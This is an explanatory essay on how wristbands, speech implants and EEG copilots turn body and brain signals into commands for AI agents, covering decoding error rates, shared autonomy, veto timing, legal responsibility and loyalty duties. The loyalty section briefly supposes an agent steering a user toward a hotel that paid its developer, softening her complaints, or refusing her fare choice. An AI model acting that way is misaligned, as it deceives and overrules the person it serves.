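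Handwriting removes this limit, because she can write anything. But at Meta's median speed, her 22-word instruction about the Lisbon flight would take about a minute to write and nine seconds to say. She may well leave out "refundable" to save time.

### Commands that nobody else notices

A wearer can write with her hand under a table or in a pocket. This lets her decline a call in a meeting without disturbing anyone, ask for help without alerting someone who frightens her, or correct an AI agent on a crowded train without other passengers hearing where she is staying.

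But the people around her lose information. If she says "book the fifteenth" aloud, a colleague can object that the conference starts on the fourteenth. He can't do that if she pinches her fingers under the table, because he doesn't know she has given a command. Someone talking to her also can't tell whether she has just asked an AI system about him. A small light on the band or glasses that shows when a command has registered would help, though it would reduce her privacy somewhat.

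A silent command is also harder to investigate. Suppose the traveller finds a payment of 615 euros that she doesn't remember approving. If she had used a voice system, there may be a recording, or a friend may have heard her. A wristband's log may contain only the word "pinch" and a time, which shows how the decoder classified the signal but isn't independent evidence of what she did.

A better log would also record the probability the decoder assigned to the gesture, whether the gate was open, and what was on the display. It could keep the raw signal too. At two bytes a reading, two seconds from a band like Meta's research device would take only about 128 kilobytes, although storing muscle signals creates privacy risks. Meta's glasses can already record the camera's view, the display and the surrounding sound in a single video. If the wearer was recording, the video would show what she was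 looking at, but it would also capture bystanders.

Even the raw signal would settle only part of the dispute. It could show that the decoder had mistaken another movement for a pinch, but if she did pinch, it couldn't show whether she was approving the payment or picking a crumb off her sleeve. The application can reduce that doubt by displaying "Paying 615 euros" for a few seconds, with a way to cancel, before it sends the money.

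## How is brain activity turned into a command, and how much is guessed?

Suppose the traveller has amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling the muscles, and can no longer use her hands or speak clearly enough for strangers to understand. A wristband requires her to move a finger, but a speech implant can produce text from words she only tries to say. The booking agent treats that text as her instructions. Some of the text comes from her brain signals, and some from statistics about which words tend to go together in English.

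### From electrodes to speech sounds

Willett, Kunz and colleagues (2023), in *A high-performance speech neuroprosthesis*, tested such a system with a woman who has ALS. Surgeons placed four arrays in her brain, each about three millimetres wide and holding 64 electrodes. Nearly all the useful information came from the two arrays in a region that controls the face and mouth. The other two were in part of Broca's area, which textbooks have long linked to speech production, but their recordings contained almost no information about the words she was trying to say.

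Each electrode records the activity of the neurons closest to it. Software reduces each electrode's recording to two numbers, called features, for every interval of 10 or 20 milliseconds. The first is how often the voltage crossed a threshold, which roughly counts nerve impulses. The second is the strength of the signal at the frequencies where those impulses appear. A system with 256 electrodes produces 512 features per interval.

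Every 80 milliseconds, a neural network uses the features to estimate the probability that the person is attempting each of the 39 speech sounds, or phonemes, of American English, and the probability of silence. If the traveller tries to say "book", the network might give 60% to "b", 25% to "p" and the rest to other sounds. Willett and colleagues found that their network tended to mix up sounds that people make in similar ways, and people make both "b" and "p" by closing their lips.

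Researchers train the network by showing the person sentences to attempt, so the researchers know which words go with which signals. The signals drift over time, so the network also needs fresh examples. Willett's participant attempted at least 260 sentences at the start of each test day. When the researchers later reran the analysis without that day's training sentences, the word error rate rose from about 24% to 30%.

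### Choosing the likeliest sentence

The last step turns the phoneme probabilities into words, with the help of a language model. The one that Willett and colleagues used was much simpler than a chatbot's, and estimated how likely each word was from the two words before it. The decoder looks for the sentence that best combines two things: how well it fits the signal, and how likely it is in ordinary English. In symbols,

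Ŵ = arg max_W P(X | W) · P(W)

*X* stands for the recorded features and *W* for a possible sentence. P(X | W) is the probability of those features if the person was attempting *W*. P(W), called the prior, is the probability of *W* before anyone looks at the signal. "Arg max" means the *W* that makes the product largest. Working systems use scores in place of these probabilities, and engineers adjust the prior's weight, but the trade-off is the same.

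Suppose the traveller wants to go to Bari, a port in southern Italy, and tries to say "fly to Bari". The signal fits "Bari" four times as well as "Paris", but "fly to Paris" is 20 times as common in the text that trained the language model. The system therefore scores "Paris" five times as high as "Bari", and the screen shows a fluent sentence that she didn't intend. The more unusual her request, the stronger the evidence from her brain has to be. Giving the language model her hotel booking in Bari would raise the score of the right city, but it would make errors more likely if she changed her plans.

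The prior usually helps, and Willett and colleagues' results give some idea of how much. Their network got 19.7% of phonemes wrong. If those errors were independent, about 58% of four-phoneme words would contain at least one, yet the finished text had a word error rate of 23.8%. When the researchers later put the same network output through a better language model, the word error rate fell to 17.4%. The brain signals hadn't changed, so this drop of about a quarter came entirely from better guessing by the software.

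Willett and colleagues conclude that good performance doesn't depend too heavily on the language model, because the decoded phonemes often made sense before it was applied. That conclusion is fair, since the brain signal rules out nearly everything the person might have said and the language model mostly chooses between similarly likely candidates. But, as with ordinary speech recognition, general knowledge of English helps little with names, dates and amounts.

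The prior also affects what mistakes look like. A typing error often produces a non-word, which is easy to spot, but a speech decoder can output only words in its vocabulary and is biased toward common sequences of them. *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* (Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues, 2026) includes some decoded sentences with the user's ratings. He marked "we were to understand or figure out in that moment" as incorrect. He rated "he was also creating a video game for killer whales" as mostly correct, so at least one word was wrong, but a reader can't tell which.

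### How accurate are speech implants now?

In 2023, Willett's participant reached 62 words a minute. Another group that year, using electrodes on the brain's surface, reported a median of 78 words a minute with a word error rate of 25%, according to the review *From deep brain stimulation to brain–computer interfaces* (2026). That system chose from about 1,000 words, compared with 125,000 in Willett's. Both systems were less useful because they got one word in four wrong, according to Scientific American's *Brain-to-Speech Tech Good Enough for Everyday Use Debuts*.

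Card, Wairagkar and colleagues (2024), in *An accurate and rapidly calibrating speech neuroprosthesis*, then reported a much lower word error rate, 2.5%, in a man with ALS, again with a vocabulary of 125,000 words. He had 256 electrodes in speech areas, twice as many as had been useful in Willett's participant. Willett and colleagues had estimated that doubling the electrodes multiplies the error rate by 0.57, which would lower their 23.8% to about 14%, so something else must have helped too. Card and colleagues mention a better language model and the man's slow speech, at 32 words a minute.

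The newest figure comes from Neuralink, which said in October 2026 that one participant in its speech trial had reached 75 words a minute with a 5.8% error rate in his first week of use. The Russian article *Neuralink подключила ИИ-агента Grok к нейроинтерфейсу для управления компьютером силой мысли* (2026) cautions that this is an early result from one person. The trial plans to enrol six people, according to its registry entry. The claim is plausible, given what university groups have published, but it is hard to compare with their results without knowing the vocabulary, or whether the participant was copying sentences from a screen or choosing his own words.

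The table applies these error rates to a 12-word instruction, such as "Book a refundable flight to Lisbon, leaving the fifteenth, returning the eighteenth." If each word has an independent probability *e* of being wrong, the chance of at least one wrong word is 1 − (1 − *e*)¹². Neuralink's figure gives 1 − 0.942¹², or about 51%.

| System | Words a minute | Word error rate | Chance of an error in 12 words |
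|---|---|---|---|
| Willett and colleagues | 62 | 23.8% | 96% |
| Surface electrodes, 2023 | 78 | 25% | 97% |
| Card and colleagues (2024) | 32 | 2.5% | 26% |
| Card and colleagues (2026), attempting to speak aloud | 31 | under 1% | under 11% |
| Card and colleagues (2026), mouthing silently | 50 | 3.5% | 35% |
| Neuralink's own figure | 75 | 5.8% | 51% |

Real errors cluster, so these percentages are probably too high, and many of the mistakes would be harmless. Only four of the 12 words ("refundable", "Lisbon", "fifteenth" and "eighteenth") could easily ruin the trip. At Neuralink's rate, there is about a 21% chance of an error in at least one of them, which is still far too high for an agent that pays without asking.

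### Two years of everyday use

UC Davis Health's *Brain-computer interface enables independent, accurate communication for man living with ALS* (2026) names the man in both papers by Card and colleagues as Casey Harrell. His care partners spend about 20 minutes each day connecting the equipment, and he then uses it without researchers present. By the time of the 2026 paper, he had used it for more than 3,800 hours, communicated almost two million words, and kept a full-time job. He averaged 56 words a minute, compared with 6.3 using a head-controlled mouse.

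UC Davis Health reports that Harrell rated 92% of his sentences as accurate or mostly correct. The breakdown is less reassuring for anyone who wants to give orders this way, because the decoder got only 53.3% of the sentences exactly right. Harrell corrected another 12.9% and left 26.1% as "mostly correct", a group that includes sentences with one wrong word. The remaining 7.7%, about 14,000 sentences, were wrong.

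Harrell's sentences averaged 10.7 words. If errors were independent, a word error rate of just under 6% would leave about 53% of sentences that long without a mistake. This is a rough estimate, because his sentences varied greatly in length, he marked them strictly, and the total includes older versions of the decoder. The word error rate was still well above the rate of under 1% in the copying test. Card and colleagues acknowledge that free conversation was not consistently as accurate as prompted sentences. Fatigue, speed and topic all affected accuracy. Harrell also came to prefer mouthing words silently because he found it easier and faster, although the decoder made more mistakes.

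Harrell can also use the same implant to move a cursor by imagining hand movements. The software converts his brain activity into a speed and direction without using a language model to predict what he meant. As with muscle signals, he can correct the cursor's path as it moves, but he can't correct a click this way.

### Speaking without a text stage

A decoder can also turn brain signals directly into sound. Neurotech Reports describes a 2025 *Nature* study from the same university in which a man with ALS spoke through a computer with no detectable delay and could change his intonation and sing simple melodies. *Stage-Based Communication Rehabilitation in Amyotrophic Lateral Sclerosis (ALS)* (2025) notes that such systems can keep a speaker's tone, speed and volume.

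This design involves less guessing because the sound comes out before a language model could tidy up the sentence, but the speech is less clear. Listeners in the *Nature* study understood somewhat under 60% of the words. The user also can't check a sentence before other people hear it. The design therefore suits a family conversation, where someone can ask him to repeat himself, much better than an instruction to a bank. If the listener is a voice agent, its speech recogniser still has to guess at the unclear words.

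### Can an implant pick up private thoughts?

All these systems decode attempted speech, in which the person tries to move her mouth and tongue even if they barely move. This is tiring, so researchers have also tried decoding inner speech, where she only imagines the words. Kunz, Krasa and colleagues (2025) did this live with three people in *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses*. With a 50-word vocabulary, the word error rates were 14% to 33%. Two of them also tried a 125,000-word vocabulary, with error rates of 26% to 54%. Even at 26%, a 12-word instruction would almost certainly contain a mistake.

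Inner speech produced brain activity that resembled a weaker version of the activity for attempted speech, in the same areas. A decoder trained only on attempted speech could therefore decode imagined sentences better than chance. So the traveller might think "I should just book it" and the agent might receive "book it".

Kunz and colleagues looked for inner speech that they hadn't asked participants to produce. One participant memorised a row of three arrows and then moved a joystick in those directions. The researchers could work out the arrows from activity in her speech area more often than chance, probably because she was repeating something like "up, right, up" to herself. They couldn't do this when she had to remember a drawn line instead, which doesn't call for words.

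In another test, two participants counted coloured shapes in a grid, and the decoded numbers tended to rise as they counted. An ordinary language model could have produced that pattern by itself, since "four" often follows "three". The researchers therefore used a model that treated each number separately, so the rising order had to come from the brain signals.

Freer thought was much harder to decode. When participants thought about a favourite film quote, for example, the decoder produced more words than when they tried to clear their minds, but the output was mostly gibberish with an occasional plausible phrase. Kunz and colleagues didn't publish these phrases, partly because they couldn't tell whether the output reflected what anyone had been thinking. That is hard to judge because the prior can turn noise into a plausible phrase, much as Whisper did with silence. Nobody in the study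 could read a person's thoughts in full sentences, but a supervisor could still lose money if a decoder picked up a single stray "yes".

### Training a decoder to ignore inner speech

Kunz and colleagues tested two safeguards. The first is for people who use attempted speech. The researchers trained the decoder on both attempted and imagined sentences, but labelled the imagined ones as silence. The decoder could learn the difference because trying to speak shifts the average level of brain activity in a way that imagining speech doesn't, even in a participant who could move only his eyes. In tests on recorded data, the retrained decoder largely ignored imagined sentences and was about as accurate as before on attempted ones. The researchers haven't yet shown that it works live.

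That method would completely silence someone who uses inner speech to communicate, so Kunz and colleagues tested an activation gate for such users. The decoder produced no text unless the user first imagined a keyword, "chittychittybangbang", chosen because it is long, distinctive and unlikely to come up otherwise. One participant tried it in 80 trials, half of them with the keyword, and the system responded correctly in 79.

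This result is promising, but the test was small and used only 50 words besides the keyword. Even if the gate never opened by mistake in the 40 trials without the keyword, the true rate of false openings could be as high as 7%. At that rate, someone who talked to herself 500 times a day would open the gate by mistake about 35 times. The real rate is probably much lower because the keyword is so unusual.

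Unlike a button, an imagined keyword might activate a brain-computer interface when the user only reads it in an instruction manual, hears a nurse say it, or wonders whether to use it. Kunz and colleagues found that listening and silent reading produce patterns similar to those of inner speech in the same brain areas, but they didn't test any of these situations.

### From a button to automatic detection

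A button is the simplest way to control when an implant decodes brain activity. Willett's participant pressed one when she had finished a sentence. According to the Polish technology site CHIP.pl, Neuralink's participants also had to press a physical button to start and stop decoding, until the company developed software that detects from brain activity when a person intends to speak. The software is valuable for people with ALS, who may eventually be unable to press a button.

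Harrell's system already worked similarly in 2024. It detected the start of his speech from neural activity alone, and ended a sentence after six seconds without speech or when he looked at an on-screen button. Card and colleagues report that the system rarely started by mistake. Automatic detection is therefore practical, at least for one man's attempted speech.

Automatic detection gives weaker protection than a button or a keyword. With a button, a command requires both a hand movement and a brain signal. With automatic detection, the same brain signals determine both whether the user is speaking and what she said, so one unusual burst of activity could make the system detect speech that isn't there and decode words she didn't intend. A keyword is also decoded from brain signals, but people rarely produce one by accident.

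Neuralink has kept a keyword for a prototype that passes tasks to an AI agent. The participant first says "Hey, Neuralink" in his mind. It is sensible to require the keyword here and not in conversation, because a conversation system that starts by mistake usually produces only an odd remark, whereas an agent might act on the mistake. Only one person has tried these features, and CHIP.pl reports that the company hasn't published detailed data on how accurately the system recognises commands.

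### Checking the text before the agent acts

Because the mistakes read as fluent sentences, only the person who meant the words can reliably spot them. Harrell sees each word on a screen as he attempts it. When he stops, the software reprocesses the whole sentence with a larger language model, which takes a median of 1.8 seconds, or about five seconds for sentences of 20 words or more. The wording can change during this step, so both an agent and the person who approves the sentence should wait for the final version.

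Harrell can then correct the text with his eyes or the cursor, and rate how accurate it was. In the 2024 version, he could spell a missed word letter by letter, which is useful for names that aren't in the vocabulary. Finally, the computer can read the sentence aloud in a voice modelled on how he sounded before his illness.

He corrected only about 28% of the sentences that were wrong at first. Leaving the rest uncorrected makes sense in conversation, where his family can work out what he meant or ask about anything strange. But a booking agent may not detect an error in a plausible command such as "fly to Paris". The application should therefore send no instruction to an agent until the user has confirmed the exact text.

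Confirming an instruction by eye is especially useful because the eye tracker doesn't depend on the implant, so a drifting brain signal can't corrupt both the instruction and the confirmation. Harrell selects a button by looking at it for half a second to a second. In tests with small targets, he was more than three times as fast with the brain-controlled cursor as with his eyes. He was faster with his eyes when the targets were large, so a confirmation button should be large.

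Eye tracking doesn't work for everyone. According to *Stage-Based Communication Rehabilitation*, the Utrecht participant who used her implant for almost seven years gradually lost the ability to use eye tracking. For such users, the system could at least prompt the user for a different kind of signal, such as an imagined squeeze of the hand, which Harrell's implant decodes separately from speech. The two signals would still share electrodes and could fail together, but probably less often than two spoken answers would.

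Checking takes little time compared with the alternatives. At Neuralink's speed, the traveller would need about ten seconds to produce a 12-word instruction and three seconds to read it. If she repeated the whole sentence whenever she found a mistake, she would need about two attempts on average, or 26 seconds in total. With Harrell's old head mouse, the same instruction would take almost two minutes.

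Her confirmations also affect later instructions. Harrell's system adds sentences he has marked as correct to its training data, which helps it keep up with changes in his brain signals. If the traveller confirmed "fly to Paris" out of habit, the system would store her attempt at "Bari" as an example of "Paris" and could become slightly more likely to repeat the mistake.

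## Who is in control when an AI system completes a neural command?

If the traveller's implant writes "fly to Paris", she can read the sentence before an agent acts on it. When she uses brain signals to steer a robotic arm towards a cup, there is no such text to check, and the signals may be too noisy to control the arm well. Engineers therefore often use shared autonomy, in which a person's signals and an AI system's own inference together determine the action.

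### What happens to a correction

The simplest form of shared autonomy adds two commands together:

u = (1 − a) u_person + a u_AI

Here u_person is the velocity the decoder reads from her brain signals, u_AI is the velocity the AI system would choose, and u is the velocity the arm receives. The number *a*, between 0 and 1, is the AI system's share.

Suppose the system wrongly predicts that she wants the cup on the left. It commands the arm to move left at 10 centimetres a second, and she commands it to move right at the same speed. With *a* at 0.2, the arm moves right at 6 centimetres a second. At 0.5 it stands still, and at 0.8 it moves left at 6 centimetres a second. Once *a* passes 0.5, she can slow the arm but can't reverse it unless her signal is stronger than the system's. At 0.9 her signal would have to be more than nine times as strong, and at 1 her correction has no effect.

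Engineers accept this because the same factor, 1 − *a*, also shrinks the decoder's errors. If *a* is 0.8, a burst of noise that would have pushed the arm five centimetres off course moves it only one. The formula does not distinguish noise from a user's change of mind, so it suppresses both equally.

Many systems adjust more readily than this, because they treat her push to the right as evidence about which cup she wants. If the system changes its guess, u_AI changes direction too. In 2013 the roboticists Anca Dragan and Siddhartha Srinivasa described a version in which the system's share can grow with its confidence about the goal. Such a system helps most when it is confident about the right goal, but it is also hardest to correct when that confidence is misplaced. It also can't switch to a goal that isn't among those it considers.

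### A copilot for a brain-controlled arm

Johannes Lee, Jonathan Kao and colleagues at UCLA tested shared autonomy with four people in *Brain–computer interface control with artificial intelligence copilots* (2025). The participants wore caps that recorded the brain's electrical activity through the scalp as an electroencephalogram (EEG). A neural network picked out patterns in the EEG and passed them to a Kalman filter, which combined each noisy new reading with the previous estimate to calculate a velocity for a cursor or a robotic arm.

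An EEG cap also picks up electrical signals from eye movements, so a decoder can seem to detect the movement a person intends when it has learned to detect where the person is looking. To prevent this, the researchers trained the network on a task in which the target's position was unrelated to the movement the person had to attempt. They then checked that the network's output didn't reveal the target's position.

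One AI copilot helped steer the cursor, which it had learned to do by trial and error over 1.2 million training steps. The other used a camera to find objects for the robotic arm.

In the cursor task, participants had to move a cursor to one of eight targets and hold it there for half a second. According to the review *Non-Invasive Brain-Computer Interfaces*, the three participants without impairments reached targets with the copilot at 2.1 times the rate they managed without it. For the fourth, who was paralysed from the waist down, the rate was 3.9 times as high. In the arm task, participants moved four blocks to marked positions. UCLA Samueli Newsroom's *AI Co-Pilot Boosts Noninvasive Brain-Computer Interface by Interpreting User Intent* (2025) reports that the paralysed participant finished in about six and a half minutes with the copilot and couldn't finish without it.

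The 3.9-fold gain therefore comes from one man, and he wasn't typical even of the volunteers. Lee and colleagues tried the system with three other people with spinal cord injuries. Two didn't produce clear enough signals when they attempted leg movements, and one left for personal reasons. The researchers note that the two might have done better with other movements.

The arm results also depend on whether people could fix their mistakes. In one version of the task, each trial ended once the person put a block down. The paralysed participant succeeded in none of 32 trials without the copilot and in ten of 32 (31%) with it. The other three participants went from 25 successes in 80 trials to 63. In the four-block version, the paralysed participant could pick up a misplaced block and try again, and the review gives his success rate as 93%. He did that task seven times, so the figure probably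 means that 26 of 28 blocks ended up in the right place. Being able to try again probably explains much of the difference between 31% and 93%.

### What the copilot looks for

The camera copilot searched its view of the table for a "small cube" and a "cross". Whenever the arm came within 2.54 centimetres of an available one, *a* in the formula jumped to 1 and the copilot picked up or put down a block by itself. The person had to get the arm close enough to the right object.

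This works well if she wants to put a block on a cross. But she may want to put it beside the cross, push it off the table or hand it to a friend. The copilot can't recognise any of these goals. If she carries the block over a cross on the way to her friend, the arm will put it down there and won't pick anything up again for five seconds.

An early version of the copilot also guessed wrong about ordinary goals. In four of the paralysed participant's seven runs, it acted only on the object that scored highest on a rule combining the object's distance with the direction of the arm's movement. Twice the arm reached the right cross but didn't put the block down, and once it ignored the right block and picked up a wrong one. The researchers counted these failures in their results.

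*AI could help brain-computer interfaces assist people with paralysis*, a Springer Nature release on Scimex, explains that copilots can help because many everyday actions have goals and follow predictable patterns. That is true, but relying on those patterns has the same drawback as it did for the language model that preferred "Paris" to "Bari". Lee and colleagues' object detector accepts any description in words, so developers could easily add "friend's hand" to its list. But the blocks on the table were at least 12 centimetres apart. In a crowded kitchen, the copilot would have more possible goals and would have to guess between objects that almost touch.

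### Does more automation work better?

*Levels of shared autonomy in brain-robot interfaces* (2026), a study by the Tokyo company Araya, reports that shared autonomy succeeded 80% of the time, compared with 66.7% for full automation. Thirty healthy adults worked in pairs in a simulated kitchen. Each person controlled a robot, and the pair had ten minutes to get the right meal and drink to both of them.

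In assisted teleoperation, people drove the robot by looking at arrows on a screen. They chose an object by looking at it for three seconds, then chose between "pick" and "place" by imagining a movement, which an EEG decoder classified as left or right. Shared autonomy was similar, except that people looked at a destination and the robot drove itself there. In full automation, they used only imagined movements to choose between two drinks and two meals, and the robot did everything else.

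| | Assisted teleoperation | Shared autonomy | Full automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sessions completed correctly | 2 of 15 | 12 of 15 | 10 of 15 |
| Sessions that ran out of time | 10 of 15 | 1 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| Average time for the task | 483 seconds | 425 seconds | 151 seconds |
| Time spent giving commands | 250 seconds | 143 seconds | 17 seconds |

The gap between 80% and 66.7% is two sessions and isn't statistically significant. Both kinds of automation did clearly better than teleoperation. The researchers caution that full automation might have done better if people had chosen their food with eye tracking, so the experiment partly compares eye tracking with EEG.

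The EEG decoder was right 59% of the time in offline tests, where guessing would give 50%. Under full automation, each pair made four choices, and a decoder with 59% accuracy would get all four right only about one time in eight. Pairs did much better than that, partly because the system acted only after decoding the same choice three times in a row.

The way sessions failed may matter more than the success rates. Most failed teleoperation sessions ran out of time, so when people had to do more of the work, a bad signal usually left the task unfinished. No fully automated session ran out of time, so the robot must have delivered the wrong drink in all five that failed.

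### A cancel command that starts something else

People in the Araya study could overrule the EEG decoder by clenching their jaws. The system highlighted the decoded action in blue, and they could cancel it by clenching before the highlight turned green. Muscle sensors detected clenches with 96% accuracy in tests, so clenches were a much better signal than the EEG.

However, a clench also made the robot carry out the other action. If the system had chosen "pick" and the user clenched her jaw, the robot would try to place the object. This saves time when one of the two options must be right, but it fails when she wants neither, perhaps because she selected the wrong object or has changed her mind about eating. A booking agent with the same design would respond to "not the morning flight" by buying the evening one. A cancel command should make the system stop and wait for a new instruction.

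### Feeling in control

The researchers also measured the sense of agency, which is the feeling of causing an action oneself. A questionnaire scored feeling in control and feeling helpless separately. The level of automation had a barely significant overall effect on feeling in control (p = 0.046), but no two levels differed significantly from each other. The difference closest to significance was between shared autonomy and full automation, with higher scores for shared autonomy (p = 0.065). Feelings of helplessness didn't differ significantly between levels. The study is weak evidence that shared autonomy preserves the sense of agency.

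Earlier experiments that the paper cites gave clearer results. Berberian and colleagues found in 2012 that more automation reduced people's sense of agency. Collier and colleagues found the same with assistive robots in 2025, even though the extra help made people more successful.

Participants still generally preferred full automation because it was less work, but they also wanted more feedback and a way to step in. The researchers suggest that people with severe paralysis might choose differently. People who can fetch their own drink in real life may value convenience more than someone who has depended on carers for years.

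The feeling of control is also a poor measure of actual control. In a 2015 experiment with a brain-controlled cursor, Nathan Evans and colleagues found that people's sense of agency depended mainly on whether the movement they saw matched the one they had intended. A copilot that predicts well could make the traveller feel strongly in control while her brain signals contribute very little, and she would discover this only when she wanted something it hadn't predicted.

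### An agent started by an imagined phrase

The agent prototype that Neuralink showed in October 2026 takes delegation much further. The company's engineers spent 72 hours in the home of a participant in VOICE, its speech trial. The Chinese news report *马斯克脑机接口最狠升级！Grok接入大脑，意念可操控AI了* (凤凰网, 2026) identifies him as Kenneth, who has had ALS for seven years. After he imagines the keyword and a task, an agent running Grok, the model from Elon Musk's AI company, takes over his computer and carries out the task. In the demonstration, the agent opened YouTube.

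With a brain-controlled cursor, a task can take dozens or hundreds of small steps, and the user has to watch throughout. With an AI agent, the user produces one phrase and the agent works out the steps. This could let someone who tires quickly finish a task they would otherwise give up on. But it also removes most of the user's chances to notice a mistake, such as when filling in each field of a booking form.

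Neuralink has published little that would help anyone judge the risk. Besides the missing accuracy data, CHIP.pl notes that there are no detailed figures for the system's speed or for the reliability of its connection to Grok. A supervisor would need answers to several other questions that the public accounts also leave open:

- How often does the imagined phrase start the agent by accident, or fail to start it?
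- How often does the agent receive a different task from the one the user intended?
- Does he see the decoded task, or a plan, before the agent begins?
- Which accounts can the agent use, and does it ask before it spends money or sends a message?
- How does he stop it, and does that still work while the agent is controlling the computer?

The company's early speed and error rate for decoded text are not enough to answer these questions, and the trial may not provide answers soon either. FDAAA TrialsTracker's *NCT07224256* lists its completion date as October 2028, and Neuralink doesn't have to report results until a year after that. Opening YouTube is a sensible first test because a mistake does no harm, but that also means it reveals little about how the system would handle a bank account.

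### Can a person take back a decoded intention?

In *The point of no return in vetoing self-initiated movements* (2016), Matthias Schultze-Kraft and colleagues measured how late people can change their minds before they act. Participants earned points by pressing a pedal while a light was green. A computer monitored their EEG for the readiness potential, a signal that tends to build up over the last second or so before a voluntary movement. When the computer detected it, the light turned red and the participant had to hold still.

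People could cancel the movement if the light changed more than about 200 milliseconds before they would have started to move. With less warning they started anyway, although they sometimes stopped before fully pressing the pedal. The 200 milliseconds includes the time it took to see the light and react, so the experiment doesn't show exactly when a purely internal change of mind comes too late.

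A brain-computer interface that acted as soon as it detected preparation for a movement could act several hundred milliseconds before the body would have, while the person could still have decided against it. It might also act when the person had not decided to move at all. Some neuroscientists think the readiness potential partly reflects random fluctuations in brain activity, which don't always end in a movement.

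Speech implants are safer because they wait for an attempt to speak, but the fastest leave no time to reconsider. In the study of expressive speech described by Scientific American, a synthetic voice produced the man's words within 10 milliseconds of the brain activity behind them. If an agent acted on each word that quickly and the traveller meant to say "book it" but broke off after "book", the agent would already be acting on half an instruction.

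A usable veto therefore needs a deliberate delay of much more than 200 milliseconds. The people pressing the pedal were waiting for a red light that could mean only one thing. The traveller has to read what the decoder wrote, which takes about three seconds for 12 words, decide whether it is right, and then signal a veto, for example by looking at a "cancel" button for one second. The delay would have to be at least five seconds. That would make a robotic arm too slow to catch a falling glass, but it would hardly matter for an agent that will spend ten minutes comparing flights.

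Even with a long delay, the action goes ahead if she is asleep, distracted or unable to make the signal. A veto is good enough for playing a video, but for a payment the agent should do nothing until she confirms.

### Who is responsible for the result?

Suppose the traveller attempts the command "pay Ann", the decoder writes "pay Dan", and the agent sends Dan 615 euros. Or suppose the decoder reads the command correctly but the agent pays the wrong Ann. In either case, does the payment count as the traveller's own action?

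Criminal law traditionally requires a voluntary act, which lawyers have often defined as a willed movement of the body. Someone who sends a threat through an implant may not move at all. In *When Thinking Is Doing* (2020), the philosophers Stephen Rainey, Hannah Maslen and Julian Savulescu argued that the law should widen its definition of action to include such cases, and should mostly treat them like any other action. They excepted some cases in which users can't fully control the brain activity that drives the device or foresee what the device will do.

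Another worry is that the law might punish thoughts. *Superintelligence, Superintimate*, an essay published by MIT's computing college, cites the ethicist Marcello Ienca's warning that reliable decoding of intentions would erase the line between thought and action on which criminal law depends. The danger would be serious if courts treated a decoded intention as an act, but smaller if the person had to take a further step, such as selecting "send", because imagining a threat and choosing to send it would then leave different records.

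Some argue that users should answer for whatever their devices do, because they choose to use the implant and know it makes mistakes, just as a driver can't blame the car for going where she steered it. But a driver can usually predict what the steering wheel will do. According to the MIT essay, tiredness, a change of medication or a deteriorating electrode can lead a decoder to assign high confidence to output the user didn't intend. With shared autonomy, the copilot also contributes to the movement. If *a* was 0.9 when the arm knocked over a lamp, it would be odd to treat the movement as wholly the user's. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls people in this position "moral crumple zones" because they absorb the blame for a system they had little control over.

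Yet excusing users from all responsibility would harm them too. Casey Harrell's colleagues presumably relied on what he wrote through his implant. If nobody could hold implant users to their word, employers and banks might refuse to accept it, and users would lose much of the independence their devices gave them.

The most defensible answer is to divide responsibility by what each party could control. The traveller is responsible for text she read and confirmed. The company is responsible for what its decoder and agent did without her confirmation, and it can insure against the errors that remain. This requires a log that records the decoded text, her confirmation and the agent's own choices separately. Without one, the traveller and the company could blame each other with no evidence either way.

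### Should the AI system owe the user loyalty?

Some errors could also serve someone else's interests. Futurism's *Nonverbal Elon Stan* describes Smith, a Neuralink recipient who can't speak and used Grok to help write his answers. Musk controls Neuralink, X and the company that makes Grok, so the article raises the question of whether he could be influencing what Smith says. There is no evidence that he did. But a reader who sees only the finished answer can't tell which parts came from Smith, and Smith might find it easier to accept a suggested sentence than to write a different one.

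One proposed remedy is a fiduciary duty, the legal obligation of a trustee or lawyer to put a client's interests first. The MIT essay proposes an independent fiduciary to hold patients' neural recordings on their behalf. The same duty could also extend to the AI layer, the software that interprets and completes a person's commands. The legal scholar Jack Balkin has argued that companies holding personal data should owe their users such duties, and Anthony Aguirre and colleagues argued in 2020 that AI systems should be loyal to the people they serve. Under such a duty, the traveller's agent couldn't steer her to a hotel because the hotel had paid the agent's developer, or soften her complaint about the implant company.

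In 2019, Lina Khan and David Pozen objected to Balkin's proposal, arguing that directors already owe duties to their company and its shareholders, which can conflict with a duty to users. A company that profits from advertising can't easily be loyal to the people it advertises to. The objection is stronger when one person controls both the implant and the agent. It is a reason to make the duty override the company's other interests, or to let users connect an agent from a different company. Letting users choose another agent would help even if courts never enforced the duty.

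It is also unclear what loyalty requires. If she orders a non-refundable fare at three in the morning, an agent that refuses is overruling a person whom others have overruled for years, but obeying may cost her 400 euros. Human fiduciaries face the same difficulty, and the usual answer is to warn the client and then follow her instructions.

A user could rarely prove that a particular suggestion from a language model was slanted, because it would look much like an unbiased one. Outside testers could look for a pattern instead, for example by giving the agent the same request thousands of times with different companies' hotels as the options.

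A loyal system can still make mistakes, such as paying Dan instead of Ann. A fiduciary usually also owes a duty of care, which could require the company to test its decoder and ask the user before risky steps. But ordinary product liability might achieve the same without a new legal relationship. The case for a fiduciary duty is therefore strongest where the AI system chooses words or actions that the user didn't specify, because a hidden conflict of interest could affect those choices without any malfunction.

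## Would a direct link to the brain help people oversee AI?

The traveller's implant does nothing until she tries to say a word or move a hand. Two other proposals are more ambitious. One would let an agent detect her brain's reaction to its mistakes, so that she could correct it without saying anything. The other, which Elon Musk and Sam Altman have both promoted, would merge people with AI so closely that they could keep up with it. Small experiments with robots provide some evidence on detecting reactions, but the case for merging still rests almost entirely on argument.

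### The brain's response to a mistake

An error-related potential is a brain response that occurs when a person notices a mistake, either their own or someone else's. On an EEG it appears as a short dip, a short peak and then a longer dip, usually within half a second, and is strongest over the centre of the scalp. People produce it without training. *Correcting Robot Mistakes in Real Time Using EEG Signals* (Salazar-Gomez, DelPreto and colleagues, 2017) tested whether a robot at MIT could use this response.

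A person in an EEG cap sat half a metre from the robot. A light showed which of two targets was correct, and the robot moved its arm sideways towards one of them, which was the correct one 70% of the time. The system recorded the person's EEG for 800 milliseconds, then took another 10 to 30 milliseconds to check whether the recording contained an error-related potential. If it did, the robot switched to the other target.

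The response is clear when researchers average many recordings, but it is hard to detect in just one. The classifier was right 64% of the time when the researchers trained it afterwards on whole sessions, compared with about 56% by chance. It did worse live because it had fewer examples to learn from. The live results also come from only four people, as the researchers excluded a fifth person's results because he had been meditating.

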